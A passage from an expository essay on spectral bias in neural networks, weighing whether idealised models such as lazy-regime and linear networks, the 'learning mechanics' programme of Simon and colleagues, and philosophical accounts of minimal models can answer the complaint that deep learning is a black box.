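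Solving equations and classifying data also have different aims. An engineer solving an equation wants every frequency of an exact solution, and can gain a lot from learning the high frequencies sooner. But labels collected by people contain mistakes, and a classifier that fitted high frequencies sooner would also fit many of those mistakes sooner.

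## Whether idealised models can answer the criticism

The exact results about frequency mostly concern idealised networks that are not used in practice, such as those with a single input or infinitely many neurons. People who call deep learning a black box are complaining about image classifiers and language models. Whether the results answer their criticism depends on how much a simplified system can explain about a complicated one.

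### The case for simple experiments

Xu and colleagues credit the discovery of spectral bias to their "faith and insistence" on systematic experiments with one input and one output. They say that researchers rarely ran such experiments and that some thought even MNIST too simple, although nobody had properly studied how a network learns a curve.

An experiment on a curve takes so little computation that the researchers could repeat it under many conditions and establish that neither random batches nor the learning rate (the size of each training step) produces the order in which a network learns frequencies. They also doubt that anyone would have tried Fourier analysis on real images without first seeing the effect on a curve, because a full transform over 784 inputs is impossible. Starting from theory had gone badly by comparison. Theorists had proposed many measures of complexity based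 on the size of the weights, but in an empirical test many of these predicted generalisation poorly, and some correlated with it in the opposite direction to the one expected.

This is a good argument about where to look first, and the measurements on images did follow from the experiments on curves. But it doesn't show that the behaviour found on curves matters most in an image classifier.

Yaoyu Zhang, who wrote the overview with Xu and Luo, made a bolder claim in a May 2025 lecture course, whose title slides read "Deep learning is no longer a black-box". Yet in the opening lecture, *Mysteries of deep learning*, Zhang (2025) also says that a framework for the mathematics has "yet to emerge" after 40 years of effort. Zhang considers every existing framework, from statistical learning theory to neuroscience, ineffective for understanding deep learning, and compares researchers to the blind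 men who each touch one part of an elephant. Zhang proposes suspending prior beliefs, accumulating facts about how networks behave, and waiting for a new framework to emerge. Spectral bias is one of the facts Zhang lists, which also include condensation and grokking.

The next lecture, *Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias* (Zhang, 2025), suggests what the slogan means. Under the heading "DNNs are not black boxes", it sets students problems such as how to keep a network from fitting noise, how to make it learn high frequencies first, and how to make it overfit on purpose. Somebody who knows about spectral bias can suggest answers: stopping training early, putting derivatives in the loss, and starting with large weights. In this sense, a network is not a black box if people can predict and control some of its behaviour. This claim is reasonable but modest. The lecture's diagram of why networks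 generalise combines spectral bias with a suitable starting point and leaves the rest "to be discovered".

One result in the lecture shows how a simple setting can yield something more widely useful. Suppose that a network in the lazy regime starts with the output h₀. Write F(y) for the function it would learn from the labels y if its initial output were zero. Because training is linear, the network ends at

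F(y) + [h₀ − F(h₀)],

where F(h₀) is what it would learn from the values of h₀ at the training points. The bracket is the part of the initial output that the network cannot reconstruct from those points, which is mostly high-frequency. To remove it, Zhang takes two copies of the network with the same initial weights and uses the difference between their outputs, divided by √2. The combined output starts at exactly zero, and the neural tangent kernel is unchanged because each copy contributes half of it. Nothing in this argument depends on the number of inputs, so it works as well for 784 as for one, provided the network stays in the lazy regime.

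### The claim that the obstacle is complexity

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues make a much broader case for idealised models. Their co-authors include Karkada and Turnbull, who worked on the formula for predicting learning curves from image statistics. The paper argues that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule, and can record every weight and gradient during training. But these ingredients interact in nonlinear ways, and nobody has found a simple description of real data.

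In the argument from idealised models, "opacity" means hidden ingredients. The argument does not answer the separate complaint that nobody can say how a trained network reaches its outputs. Even a complete list of a network's billion weights would not explain this to a human reader.

They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
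|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Kernel methods; networks without activation functions | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width or depth | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Error falls as a power of data, network size or computation | The laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
| Training settings that theorists can disentangle | Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones | The Reynolds number |
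| Universal behaviour | Different networks form similar internal representations | Different materials behave alike near a critical point |

Among the solvable settings, networks without activation functions bear most directly on frequency. They can compute only linear functions, but their training is still nonlinear because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. In the smallest case the output is abx, the target is sx, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the two weights start out equal, the product u = ab grows at the rate

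du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Starting from u = 0.001, a component with s = 1 reaches half its final size at about t = 3.5, and one with s = 0.1 at about t = 23. A larger network of this kind therefore learns its task in distinct stages, with strong components before weak ones. But every component is a linear function of the inputs, so none oscillates. Simon and colleagues compare this with the simple-to-complex order in which ordinary networks learn, and cite the early papers on spectral bias as examples. Learning in stages is therefore more general than spectral bias, and frequency is only one way to rank the stages.

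One of the empirical laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Most theorems about spectral bias assume infinitely small steps, so they don't cover this behaviour.

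The work on training settings has the clearest practical use. Engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one, if they scale the weights and learning rates according to the theory. The other laws are less well understood. Nobody can yet use the properties of the data and the network to predict, across realistic cases, how fast error will fall with more data.

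Many theorists believe that a finite network approximates an infinite one, just as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They also think that the lazy limit, which gives the exact learning rates for each frequency, is probably the wrong one to study, because the network's features do not change in it. Dividing the output by the width m instead of √m gives a different limit in which the features do change.

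### The comparison with the harmonic oscillator

Simon and colleagues hope that solvable networks will do for deep learning what the harmonic oscillator did for physics. The oscillator is a weight on a spring that pulls it back with a force proportional to its distance from its resting point. Physicists use this model far beyond springs, because the force near almost any stable resting point is nearly proportional to the displacement. They can also calculate the model's error. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to either side, the model gives a period about 0.2 per cent too short, and for a swing of 90 degrees, about 15 per cent too short.

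The lazy regime is the closest equivalent. It too is a straight-line approximation around a starting point, and it becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. It may describe part of current practice, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished language model further for a particular purpose, is nearly linear in this sense. But they also say the approximation leaves out feature learning and often overestimates how many examples a network needs.

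The idealised model of a pendulum becomes more accurate as the swing shrinks towards zero, and the infinite-width model of a neural network becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Experiments on sin(x) + sin(5x) have no similar guarantee, because going from one input to 784 is a large change. It adds directions and a vast number of low-frequency patterns that a curve does not have. Researchers therefore have to test each finding about curves again in high dimensions.

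### Frequency judged by seven requirements

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Research on frequency meets some of these requirements much better than others.

A fundamental theory starts from the training process and eventually justifies its assumptions about the weights. The derivations of spectral bias start from gradient descent, but the theorem for general deep networks assumes without proof that the weights stay bounded. The exact results assume that the weights hardly move, which has been proved only for extremely wide networks.

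A theory must make unambiguous quantitative statements to count as mathematical. Theorists have a formula for how fast a wide two-layer network learns each frequency, but for ordinary deep networks they have only an upper limit on that speed, which contains an unknown constant.

Idealised models have predicted well where researchers can measure the relevant frequencies. Theorists correctly predicted how training time grows with frequency on a circle, and what curve a wide network fits between its training points. In high dimensions, prediction is often difficult because the frequencies are hard to measure, as they were for the deep operator networks.

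Frequency analysis is weakest on comprehensiveness. Simon and colleagues want a single account of training, hidden representations and final weights, but frequency describes only the function a network computes. Condensation describes the weights, but no theorem connects it to the order in which a network learns frequencies. The deep frequency principle connects frequency to the hidden layers, but it is only an observation.

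Frequency is intuitive, and anyone can watch a network fit the broad shape of a curve before its ripples. But people relying on this intuition have confused response frequency with image frequency, and have mistaken a large relative error for a sign of slow learning.

Simon and colleagues hope for less tuning of training settings, tools for designing data sets, and firmer foundations for AI safety. Frequency analysis has instead mainly helped engineers choose inputs and losses for networks that solve equations.

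Xu and colleagues are humble about the limits of their theory. They call their general theorem coarse and admit that their model for wide networks is hard to interpret in high dimensions. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to work for realistic networks and to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, whereas the theory of frequency works best in such cases.

Spectral bias plays a small part in their own agenda, as one of several names for the idea that networks prefer simple functions. They say theorists have made this idea precise only in very specific settings. One of their ten open questions is whether networks minimise some general measure of complexity and, if so, which one.

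### Objections to the project

Simon and colleagues answer several arguments that a theory of deep learning is impossible or pointless. One is that decades of work have failed to produce such a theory. They reply that deep learning's successes are recent and have given theorists new phenomena to measure, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They concede that a theory of an entire language model is a long way off, but think partial theories can help sooner, as the rules for learning rates already do.

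Some people think that humans need not work out the theory because AI will do it first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that humans need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems. The forecast about breakthroughs is the weakest part of this reply, but the argument about oversight does not depend on it.

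Critical reviewers of the paper accept that some theory is emerging but doubt how much it will cover. They point out that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so it would be a theory of part of deep learning at best. So far, they say, it has mostly explained results that people already knew. Even its main practical success, the transfer of learning rates, can be derived from simple toy models or found by experiment. Engineers who build language models have told one reviewer that they get little use from the academic theory. These are fair objections to the confidence of the paper's title. They also apply to the theory of frequency, because its main successes are in scientific computing and its closest result for language models concerns parity.

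Theorists have had trouble connecting their work with the most advanced language models, and another critic suggests that the explanation for these models may lie in the data instead of in sophisticated theories of learning. No method can do well on completely arbitrary data, so a network that does well on a new task must be exploiting some structure that the task shares with its training data. Nobody has a good theory of what that structure is. An obvious objection is that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too.

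Simon and colleagues say that the field needs both theories, and the evidence on frequency supports this view. The order in which a network learns depends on how much the data vary in each direction as well as on the network itself, and the random-label experiment had already shown that the network alone cannot explain generalisation.

### What an idealised model can explain

Philosophers of science have long asked how a false model can explain a real system. The usual answer is that the model shares the system's important features. Batterman and Rice (2014) reject this in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They think such a model can explain because we can show why the details that distinguish many different systems make no difference to the large-scale behaviour they share.

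Their main example is a crude model of a fluid, in which imaginary particles hop around a hexagonal grid. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as a real fluid, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Water contains no such grid, but physicists can repeatedly replace groups of neighbouring sites with their averages and show that most of the details don't affect the large-scale flow. It matters only that particles interact locally, that the total momentum and number of particles are conserved, and that the grid is sufficiently symmetrical. Systems that converge to the same large-scale description under this procedure belong to one universality class.

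The philosopher Marc Lange objected that if a toy model explained a real fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid would explain the model just as well. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they explain the pattern common to the whole class, not the behaviour of any one member. For networks, whether the number of inputs is an irrelevant detail depends on which pattern is being explained.

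One pattern is that errors at very high frequencies shrink slowly. The general theorem of Luo and colleagues covers this for networks of any depth with any number of inputs, provided its smoothness conditions hold. For this pattern, a network that fits a curve and one that classifies photographs can belong to the same class, and the simple one is a legitimate stand-in for the other. Here the theory of frequency comes closest to the kind of explanation Batterman and Rice describe.

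Another pattern is that networks do well on new photographs. The number of input variables matters here, because with hundreds of them a preference for low frequencies leaves most of the function undetermined. There is also no general procedure for averaging the extra variables away. Projecting pictures onto one direction works for a lazy network with very many data points spread evenly over a sphere, where the averaged error follows an equation of its own because the kernel treats all directions alike. Photographs have no such symmetry, so the averaged error can depend on errors that the averaging hides.

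*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* also defends explanation by universality classes. It contrasts this with the more common view, which it attributes to Angela Potochnik among others, that an idealised model must be accurate about the causes that make a difference, or that matter in the context, but may distort the rest. Judging the one-dimensional calculation by this view gives much the same verdict. The calculation gets one cause right, the smoothness of the neurons, which experimenters confirmed when they changed the activation function and the order disappeared. It omits another cause, the uneven variance of the data. This omission matters to a researcher who studies image classifiers, though not to an engineer who fits a curve.

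Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, judges whether a model provides understanding by the evidence connecting it to the real world. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of actor occupy a board and move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. The board ends up segregated, which shows how mild preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but only evidence about real people can show whether they did. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and she applies the idea to networks that scientists use. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs provides more understanding than an equally complicated one that predicts diseases from medical records, because doctors already know how the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties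 about Link Uncertainty*, notes that many now share Sullivan's view that this uncertainty is a serious obstacle.

The same test applies when a small network serves as a model of a large one. Experiments on curves show how a network with far more weights than data points could still learn a smooth function. Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks give some evidence that this explanation carries over to real classifiers, mostly along the directions in which pictures vary most. The evidence is much weaker for current language models, because researchers have no standard way to measure response frequency on text.

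Sullivan also argues that scientists can learn about the world from a network without understanding how it works inside. Other philosophers reply that this depends on what counts as understanding. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, but nobody can state the rule that a trained network follows. A network may also predict well by relying on an accidental correlation, in which case it does not explain what it predicts. These philosophers suggest that a theory of generalisation would help, because a network with a guaranteed limit on its errors is less likely to depend on such correlations. The limits derived from frequency do not provide this assurance, because even a network that recognises cows by the grass behind them could satisfy them. The wider dispute continues, and Beisbart (2025) asks in *Digging deeper with deep learning* under what conditions networks give people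 explanatory understanding.

### Theory and interpretability

A research project at the University of Bern also separates the lack of theory from opacity, which it calls a lack of interpretability. It links opacity to the "right to explanation" for automatic decisions in European data-protection law, and adds that nobody is sure what this right requires. Somebody refused a loan by a network would presumably want to know why. The order in which the network learned its frequencies doesn't explain the refusal, because that order is the same whether the network grants the loan or refuses it.

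Simon and colleagues propose that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, would be its biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be its psychology. They accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

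Interpretability research and a theory of training could help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron outputs, that a mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, and that each concept is active on only a few inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and why such mechanisms form. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, after researchers found Fourier features in networks trained to do modular arithmetic, theorists set out to explain mathematically why training produces them.

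Another open question that Simon and colleagues list is how to define the features a network learns. Frequency analysis cannot answer this question, because it describes the function a network computes and not the neurons that compute it.
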